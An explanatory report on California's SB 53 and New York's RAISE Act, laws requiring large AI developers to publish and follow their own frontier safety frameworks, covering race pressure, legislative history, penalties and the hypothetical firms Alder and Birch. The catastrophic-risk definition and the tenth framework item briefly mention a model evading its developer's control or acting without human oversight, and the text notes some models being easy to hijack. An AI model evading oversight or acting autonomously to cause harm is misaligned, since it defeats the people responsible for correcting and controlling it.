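# Laws that require AI developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks

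## What these laws are and why they were written

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring the largest developers of artificial intelligence to write, publish and follow a document explaining how they will keep their most advanced models from contributing to a catastrophe. The developer decides most of what the document contains, but the state can penalize the developer for breaking it. California's statute, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), calls the document a "frontier AI framework". *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for lawmakers from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a bill that "does not prescribe any particular standards" but requires a company to explain whether and how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then to do as it has explained.

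Very few companies fall under these laws. The state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and California requires a framework only from frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union has a counterpart that requires frameworks to cover more.

People disagree about whether the design works. A binding framework might make a company do safety work that it would otherwise drop under competitive pressure. It might also favor the companies that promise least, since they have fewer commitments to break.

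### What a voluntary framework contains

Companies were writing these documents before any law required them to. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. These frameworks were voluntary, and a company could rewrite or withdraw its own without breaking any law written for such documents.

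Most safety frameworks center on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". If a model turns out to be able to do a particular dangerous thing, the company takes a step it chose in advance.

Suppose a company called Alder worries that its chatbot could teach an amateur to make a dangerous virus. Its framework sets a capability threshold, which a model crosses if it gives someone with an undergraduate biology degree substantial help in producing a known pathogen. To test for this, forty such people plan the work, half with the model and half with only a search engine. The model has crossed the threshold if the group using it succeeds more than twice as often. The framework's safeguards are a filter that blocks requests for such help and tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and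 run). Its decision rule is that Alder will not release a model that has crossed the threshold until outside testers have tried for two weeks to get past the filter and failed.

Real frameworks are usually vaguer than Alder's. The Anthropic policy that METR surveyed set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and how strict that threshold is depends on how "significantly" is read. Microsoft grades abilities as low, medium, high or critical, and prefers descriptions to numbers because the science is young. xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmarks. All twelve companies in the survey describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. All twelve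 also provide for changing the policy later.

### Race pressure

Suppose Alder's new model crosses the threshold in March and the filter needs four more months of work. A rival, Birch, will release a model of similar ability in April. If Alder keeps its promise, Birch has the market to itself until July, and Alder may permanently lose some customers, investors and researchers. If Alder amends its framework, it can release in April too. Birch's managers can reason the same way about Alder. Each company therefore has a reason to cut the work short and to expect the other to do the same, even if both would prefer that both waited. This incentive, called race pressure, is strong because the company that waits bears the loss, while most of the benefit of waiting goes to other people.

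A voluntary framework is weak against race pressure because a company loses so little by breaking its promise. Employees may object, customers may notice, and journalists will write about it, but the harm to the company is small compared with losing a market. The harm is even smaller when every company is racing, because each can point to the others.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the best-known case. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 the company issued a rewritten version, which it still described as a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the new version dropped the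 pledge to pause. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The fuller argument in the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, is that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. A company that would rather not pause has an obvious interest in believing this, but the argument may still be right. It supports rules that bind every developer at least as much as it supports one company relaxing its own. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without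 some action from regulators.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Frequent revisions don't necessarily weaken a framework, since the science changes quickly and a fixed one would soon be useless. But rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that a developer can revise at will.

### Three ways to regulate

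A legislature that wants AI developers to keep doing safety work under competitive pressure must decide what to require. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sets out three options, which differ in the stage of a firm's work at which the state intervenes.

Under what Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based regulation, the state prescribes measures. It might order every meat plant to install a certain kind of refrigeration, or every AI developer to install a certain kind of filter. Under performance-based regulation, the state prescribes a result and leaves the means to the firm. It might limit the bacteria allowed in a sample of meat, or prohibit models that give an amateur real help with a pathogen. Under management-based regulation, the state requires firms to plan, and usually to follow their plans. A meat plant must work out where contamination could enter, choose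 its own limits at those points, monitor them and correct failures. An AI developer must write a safety framework and follow it.

The first two options require information that AI regulators often lack. To prescribe measures, a regulator has to know which ones work, and developers know more about their models than any agency does. To prescribe a result, the regulator has to observe it, and the result that matters most in AI is a catastrophe that has not happened. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that management-based regulation can be effective where firms differ considerably and results are hard for regulators to monitor. They saw other advantages in that firms can experiment and people are more likely to think their own organization's rules reasonable. They also warned that such regulation involves the state in several stages of a firm's work, and that nobody is quite sure what "good management"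 is. How well such rules have worked in other industries is a separate, empirical question.

The idea is older than Coglianese and Lazer's name for it. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite (1982) proposed it as a remedy for corporate crime. He had interviewed executives and officials, many of them in the drug industry, and found that companies could inspect themselves far better than governments could inspect them. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters came unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date in advance. Yet firms more capable of regulating themselves were, Braithwaite wrote, "not necessarily more willing". A voluntary program would catch the violations that cost the company money, but managers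 would commonly ignore recommendations that cost the company more than it stood to gain.

Braithwaite proposed that the government require each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances, so that regulation would still draw on the company's expertise. An agency would hear from citizens' groups, then approve the rules or send them back as too weak. The company would pay for its own independent inspectors, and their head would commit a crime by failing to tell the agency when management overruled them. Breaking the company's own rules would also be an offense. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) developed the scheme as a middle path between self-regulation and detailed government command.

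Ayres and Braithwaite's case for letting rules differ from firm to firm, instead of imposing one strict standard on all of them, draws partly on the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. If a firm cares only about money and faces a one-in-ten chance of a $20 million penalty, breaking the rule costs it $2 million on average, so it will obey only if obeying costs less. As a standard tightens, the cost of obeying climbs steeply while the expected penalty stays roughly the same. The firms that comply protect the public better, but more firms stop complying, and past some point overall protection falls. That point differs between firms, so rules fitted to each could in theory protect the public better than any single standard.

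Under enforced self-regulation, however, the agency could not approve private rules that fell below minimum standards set by the legislature. Coglianese and Lazer's category is wider and includes laws under which no official approves the plan. SB 53 fits this wider category but lacks the approval step that Braithwaite thought necessary.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, State Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), went further by both requiring developers to plan and setting a limit on results. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, and some models that developers built by retraining them.

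Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a "safety and security protocol", the predecessor of the frontier AI framework. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it, and the developer had to follow it as written and publish a redacted copy. These requirements were management-based regulation. But under the bill, even a developer that followed its protocol could not release a covered model, or use it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

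In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the ban, saying it would apply "only in extreme cases" and did not amount to a licensing system. Developers could have released a model without the state's permission, but they would have needed to be able to defend the decision afterwards.

To enforce these duties, the California Legislature's bill would have required an outside audit every year from 2026, a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations updating which models the law covered. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If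 that computing power cost $100 million, the penalty could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could also have considered whether its protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with comparably powerful models, so a weak protocol could have been used as evidence against the developer.

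Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) first objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous or worse. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to basic functions. Any solution, he wrote, had to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. But he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe to act, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted", with clear and severe consequences for bad actors. He did not specifically criticize the bill's ban on unreasonable risk.

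Newsom then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared on June 17, 2025 and took no position on any particular bill. By then, some of the evidence Newsom had wanted existed, much of it from the companies. In April OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

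Bommasani and colleagues summed up their approach as "trust but verify". The reason for trust is that developers understand their own models best. The case for verifying came largely from history. Tobacco companies had research confirming that smoking was harmful while they told the public the question was open, and ExxonMobil's scientists modeled global warming accurately while the company called such projections speculative. The report does not accuse AI developers of the same motives, but it does find them secretive. An index of 14 major developers gave them average scores of 47 percent for openness about risks and 31 percent for openness about what they did to reduce them. The remedies the report discusses are public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It also argues that where competition discourages companies from joining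 in safety frameworks, policy should give them incentives to write down safety practices and follow them.

Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener turned that advice into legislation. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments to SB 53 on July 9, 2025. They added duties to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to a bill that already had provisions to protect whistleblowers and create a public computing cluster. The stated purpose was to create a "level playing field" by writing the companies' voluntary commitments into law. SB 53 did not revive SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk or its Board of Frontier Models. By September, amendments meant to answer opponents had also removed a requirement for independent audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

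SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, according to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 exactly a year earlier. The new law keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, although Newsom's first objection to that bill was that it covered only the largest models.

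## California's SB 53: how a company's own framework becomes binding

SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, makes a company's safety framework legally binding and lets the attorney general enforce it in court. Most of the other clauses specify which companies are covered, which dangers a framework must address, and how much companies must disclose to the public and the state.

### Who has to write a framework

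The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies, subsidiaries and companies under the same control, so a big firm cannot avoid this category by training its models in a small subsidiary.

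A developer must add the computing used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) to that of the original training run, so it cannot stay under the threshold by splitting up the training. If the original run took 8 × 10^25 operations and later training took another 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model.

Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, but they must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law's penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that ignored these duties would break the law without risking a fine under that section.

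*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models had crossed SB 53's computing threshold when Newsom signed the bill, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Singer and Phillips-Robins expected other major developers to cross it soon. They noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold, although a US government testing center had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

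In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to the revenue test. They argued that the bill should cover models based on their risk, not their developer's size. The governor's own experts, Bommasani and colleagues, had called such company-level thresholds "generally undesirable" because small firms can build influential and risky models. The legislature partly conceded the point. In the act's findings, which AGORA reproduces, it accepted that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

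### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A framework under SB 53 has to deal only with catastrophic risk, so a danger outside the definition is outside the framework duty as well. To qualify, a risk must be foreseeable and material. It must be a risk that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

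- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

There must be both the harm and the conduct. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 200 people, the death toll would be high enough, but the model would have done none of the three listed things.

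The law also excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form outside AI models, risks from lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as a loss of property.

Legislators both widened and narrowed this definition before enacting the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, describes a version that required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, which the committee's amendments lowered to 50. That version counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, and it covered models able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted text drops the "scheme, or course of conduct" wording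 and covers cyberattacks only when they occur without meaningful human oversight.

Under these changes, a criminal who closely supervises a model while it helps to shut down a power grid is providing human oversight, so the attack seems to fall outside the clause on cyberattacks however much damage it does. If a model acting alone stole $5 million from each of 300 firms, the total would be $1.5 billion, but a court would have to decide whether the thefts were a single incident.

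### The duty and the ten matters

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* says a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The July version of the bill required developers to write, implement and publish a framework, but did not include the words "comply with". Before those words were added, a company that disregarded one of its framework's rules might have argued that it had still implemented the framework by setting up the committees and procedures described in it.

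The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. building national standards, international standards and accepted industry practice into the framework;
2. setting capability thresholds for models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model has crossed them;
3. applying safeguards in light of those tests;
4. reviewing the tests and the adequacy of the safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
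5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model is different enough to need a new public report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. running the company so that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the people or systems overseeing it.

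The list is fairly demanding about which subjects a framework must cover. The fourth and tenth items, for instance, cover models that the public may never use. But the developer only has to describe its approach to each subject. It must explain how it approaches outside testing, for example, but does not have to hire an outside tester.

The July draft included requirements that are not in the enacted list. Developers would have had to describe their protocols "in specific detail", including the actions they would take when a model reached each threshold. They would also have had to explain how far outsiders could reproduce their tests and whether the developers could promptly shut down the copies of a model they controlled.

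It is therefore unclear how little a company can write and still comply. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, argues that a company could declare, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The Assembly committee's analysis gives this some support because it describes a duty to explain "whether and how" a developer manages catastrophic risk.

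SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A page announcing that a company has no protocols would hardly fit that definition, so a court could find an empty framework unlawful. A vague framework might still pass, because a company that promises to weigh the evidence and take suitable steps has described an approach, however loosely.

### Changes, reports and redactions

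A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so it can leave the text unchanged if it finds nothing to revise.

If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material", and it does not require advance notice or official approval of the justification. Because the deadline comes after the change, a company could apparently work under new rules for up to a month before anyone outside it learned of them.

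The law also requires a company to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, the company's website and a way to get in touch. A large frontier developer must add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfill the framework. It can put all of this in the system card (the technical document that many developers publish with a new model).

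These reports let outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, at least roughly. They are weaker than those in the July draft, which would have included the company's reasons for releasing the model and the limitations of the tests behind that decision. A developer also has considerable influence over how often it must report, because its framework describes how it decides that a modified model is different enough to need a report.

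Models that stay inside the company get less public scrutiny. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish these assessments on their websites.

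A developer may redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. SB 1047 would have allowed the attorney general to request unredacted copies of a developer's records. SB 53 has no equivalent clause, so the attorney general would have to use powers from other laws to see the unredacted versions.

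SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body.

### How a company incurs a penalty

Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), a copy of the penalty section, lists four grounds for a fine. One is failing to report a critical safety incident, and the other three can arise from the framework and related documents.

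The attorney general can seek a fine against a large frontier developer for a missing or non-compliant document, even if the company's safety work is good. This applies if the developer publishes no framework, leaves out one of the ten matters, releases a model without a transparency report, or materially changes its framework without publishing the new version in time.

The law also prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it has followed its framework. This ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so an executive's claim in an interview could presumably count.

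The third and distinctive ground is that the company "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The attorney general has to show that the company did not do what its framework committed it to do, but does not have to show that the breach hurt anyone or even made a catastrophe more likely.

SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, but this exception covers only statements. Suppose a framework promises two weeks of outside testing, and a manager honestly misreads the schedule and releases the model after ten days. If the company announces that it completed the testing, the announcement may be excusable, but the early release is still a failure to comply. Because the fine depends on the severity of the violation, good faith might reduce it, but the text does not make good faith a defense for failing to comply.

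The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but the law has no rule for counting violations, so the total penalty for a serious breach is hard to predict. If a company keeps a model on the market for 90 days without a safeguard its framework requires, that could count as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million, or as 90 violations, with a maximum of $90 million. The attorney general might also try to count each model or each missing safeguard as a separate violation.

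Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, not an injured person or a rival that bore the expense of following its own framework. The Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential summaries but cannot fine anyone. SB 1047 would have authorized the attorney general to ask a court to stop a release, but SB 53's penalty section does not.

The attorney general must also find out about a breach before suing over it, and the law provides for no inspections. ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers (whom the law protects from retaliation) and the attorney general's own suspicions, and so probably to catch only fairly egregious cases. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach behind SB 53 more hopefully, as one that empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims.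 The statute gives officials more information than they had, but much of it comes from the companies whose claims they would be checking.

### What legislators cut

The Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, before the bill required developers to write a framework. It approved the final version on September 13, 2025 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Between the two votes, the bill grew considerably and then shrank. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the law had been weakened after technology industry lobbying.

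The independent audits are probably the most important loss. From 2030, every large developer would have had to hire an outside auditor each year and give it access to the materials it reasonably needed. The auditor would have sent the attorney general a summary of its report. The committee chose 2030 because there were few qualified auditors and it wanted to give the market time to grow.

Each audit would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol. This is a compliance audit, an outside check of whether a company did what its framework and the law require, rather than an adequacy review, which judges whether the framework would keep risk acceptably low if the company followed it. The auditor would also have had to list every instance where the protocol was too unclear to tell whether the company had complied. The bill set no penalty for vagueness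 itself, but the attorney general would have received a yearly summary of the audit, and companies would have known that an outsider was checking their promises for clarity.

The July draft scaled penalties according to whether a violation was knowing and whether it created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe. The change to the penalties is therefore more complicated than the cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million that is usually described.

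| Type of violation | Maximum in the July draft | Maximum in the enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no material risk | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing with no material risk, or unknowing with material risk | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with material risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with material risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

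The lower maximum helped only repeat offenders who knowingly endangered people. For minor violations the maximum rose a hundredfold, and companies lost the 30-day period for correcting a first mistake. The trade groups objected to these changes, calling a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asking for at least 60 days to correct violations. Since the fine must reflect severity, a court is unlikely to impose anything near the maximum for a late document. But the law no longer sets a higher maximum for the worst conduct.

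Legislators also removed a provision that would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by rule as the technology changed. The provision did not cover what a framework must contain. In place of that rulemaking power, the Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that only the legislature can adopt the changes. So if more efficient training makes it possible to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, California will have to pass another bill to cover them.

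### What the law leaves to the developer

SB 53 does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk. A developer could estimate that its new model had a one-in-ten chance of contributing to a catastrophe within a year, publish that estimate, and release the model. If its framework permitted the release and its documents met the law's requirements, the developer would not have violated SB 53. Other laws might still make it liable for any resulting harm.

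The law deliberately requires no particular safeguard, so a framework does not have to include a filter, a security standard or a way to shut a model down. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". No official approves a framework or a model before release.

ARI considers this the wrong choice, at least as a model for federal law. It mainly objects that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it discovers in a model it has already released. It also quotes Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

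Supporters of the law reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good standards. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but it is less convincing against a general duty to take reasonable care, which need not name any technology and so would not go out of date in the same way.

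Anthropic supported SB 53 in a letter to the Assembly committee, arguing that the bill would let developers compete on a level playing field, without a growing temptation to cut safety work and disclosure. Every large frontier developer must publish certain information and keep its commitments, but companies remain free to make very different commitments.

Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, among other choices about putting the law into practice. SB 53 gives no agency the power to settle the matter by regulation, so unless the legislature acts, the answer will have to come from the cases the attorney general brings and the courts decide. The attorney general and a state senator have also introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to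 strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

### Two frameworks and the same release

Alder and Birch, the two invented companies from the race pressure example, show how much depends on a framework's wording. Suppose both are large frontier developers and both use Alder's threshold, T, for help with a dangerous virus. Alder promises in its framework that it "will not release a model above threshold T without safeguard X", where X is a filter that outside testers have failed to get past. Birch promises in its framework that for models above T it "will consider appropriate safeguards". In March each company finds that its new model is above T, and neither has a working filter.

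If Alder releases its model on April 2 anyway, it has failed to comply with its framework and owes a penalty of up to $1 million, or more if a court finds several violations. Alder is liable even though nobody has misused the model and Birch has released a similar one. If Alder also announces that it followed its framework, it has probably made a false statement, unless it honestly and reasonably believed the filter was ready.

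Birch can release its model on the same day without breaking its promise. It only has to consider safeguards, so its managers might meet, discuss a filter, decide the delay would cost too much, and record the discussion. The attorney general could argue that this was not real consideration, or that Birch's sentence has too little content to describe how the company applies safeguards. Either argument might succeed in an extreme case, but the text of SB 53 does little to support either. The July draft would have strengthened the second argument, because it required a developer to specify what it would do when a model crossed each threshold.

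Birch would still have to disclose that its model had crossed T, because its transparency report must summarize the tests it ran under its framework and their results. Like Alder, it would be liable for a false statement if it claimed to have strong protections when it had none. The public would know more about Birch's model than it would without the law, but would be no better protected from the model unless the disclosure embarrassed Birch into building the filter.

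Suppose Alder amends its framework first. On April 1 its managers replace the promise about safeguard X with Birch's sentence, and on April 2 they release the model. On the most natural reading of SB 53, Alder has complied, because the law requires a company to follow its framework and Alder's no longer requires a filter. Alder has until May 1 to publish the new text with a justification, which can be just that Birch was about to release a similar model.

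If Alder released the model on April 2 but didn't amend its framework until April 10, it would have broken the law, and nothing in SB 53 lets a later amendment cure an earlier breach. The transparency report due at release must also cover the steps Alder took to fulfill its framework. If the old version were still on its website, a reader would naturally assume that the filter was in place, and the attorney general could call that misleading. The safest course would be to publish the amendment before the release, which would be somewhat embarrassing but would not lead to a fine.

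A company can prevent itself from using a last-minute amendment to excuse a release. The sixth of the ten matters is how a developer updates its framework, and Alder's commitments on this are as binding as the rest. If its framework delayed every change until 60 days after publication, an amendment published on April 1 could not excuse a release on April 2. Alder could not avoid the wait by deleting the provision, because the deletion would also be delayed 60 days. But SB 53 does not require such a provision, and a company that expects to need a quick amendment has good reason to leave it out.

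## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315: a state office and an outside auditor

California's SB 53 gives no agency the power to decide how detailed a framework must be, and it requires no outside check on whether a company follows its own. New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53's text, and each tried to fill one of these gaps. New York created an office that can make rules, and Illinois required every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. New York's legislature had first passed a much stronger measure, a ban on releasing models that were too dangerous, but gave it up in negotiations with the governor.

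### The bill New York passed in June 2025

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) passed both houses of New York's legislature on June 12, 2025. Like California's vetoed SB 1047, it combined a duty to plan with a limit on results. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, before releasing a frontier model a large developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and show the attorney general the full text on request. It would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

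The bill also required appropriate safeguards and prohibited the release of any model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime.

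The ban applied regardless of what a developer had promised, so a weak framework would have been no defense. Under SB 53, Birch can release a model that helps amateurs make a dangerous virus because its framework only commits it to "consider" safeguards, and Alder can do the same if it amends its framework the day before. Under New York's June 2025 bill, the attorney general could have ignored both frameworks and argued that releasing such a model without a working filter was an unreasonable risk. Birch could have disputed the meaning of "unreasonable", and a court would have had little precedent to go on.

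An early New York State Senate version of the bill required a yearly compliance audit and prohibited retaliation against employees who warned of serious risks. According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, legislators removed both provisions before the final vote, and the audit had raised concerns about its cost and effectiveness. Five days after the vote, the experts advising California's governor recommended third-party audits.

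### The governor's rewrite

Governor Kathy Hochul began negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with a near copy of California's SB 53. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that the two sides first seemed to be at a stalemate, because Hochul treated the proposal as her best offer and legislators could not accept a bill weakened that much. They eventually agreed to use California's text with some additions.

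Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, on the condition that the legislature would rewrite it the following year, an agreed rewrite that lawyers call a chapter amendment. Legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, the second chamber passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

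| | Passed in June 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that need a safety plan | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Safeguards | Appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Whatever the developer's framework provides |
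| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty for a later violation | $30 million | $3 million |
| New state office with rulemaking power | No | Yes |

In her message approving the bill, Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). That is a fair description of a ban on "unreasonable risk". The final version, however, does not address how safe a model must be.

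The change from computing costs to revenue also exempts some developers that spend heavily on training but earn little. A start-up that spent $300 million on training and earned $50 million a year would have needed a protocol under the June bill, but it needs no framework under the final law. City & State New York noted that the original test would also have covered companies in countries such as China, which generally have lower revenues.

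The legislators did win a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. California allows 15 days, as did Hochul's first proposal, but New York kept the June bill's 72 hours. That period can start as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. But the final law covers fewer incidents. Under the June bill, the theft of a model's weights was reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. In the final text, unauthorized access to the weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer may not have to report a theft that hurts no one unless it fits another part of the definition.

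The legislators also changed the wording of the central duty. California requires a framework to describe how a developer "approaches" the ten matters. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the final text, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, another law firm's summary, calls the two states' required frameworks identical. The list of subjects is the same, but the change in wording could matter in a dispute. Birch's promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" arguably describes an approach, but it is much harder to call it a detailed description of how Birch handles a model that can help someone make a virus.

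New York thus recovered part of what California had cut from SB 53, whose July 2025 draft had asked for protocols "in specific detail". Assembly Member Alex Bores, one of the RAISE Act's two sponsors, said the outcome proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Bores and the other sponsor, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, had reason to present the deal as a victory. They got more than California had on detail and reporting times, but no limit on a company's freedom to release a dangerous model.

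### What the New York office can require

The new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. It will receive incident reports and, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from companies' internal use of their models. From 2028 it must publish a yearly report, which can recommend changes to the act. Large developers pay the office's costs.

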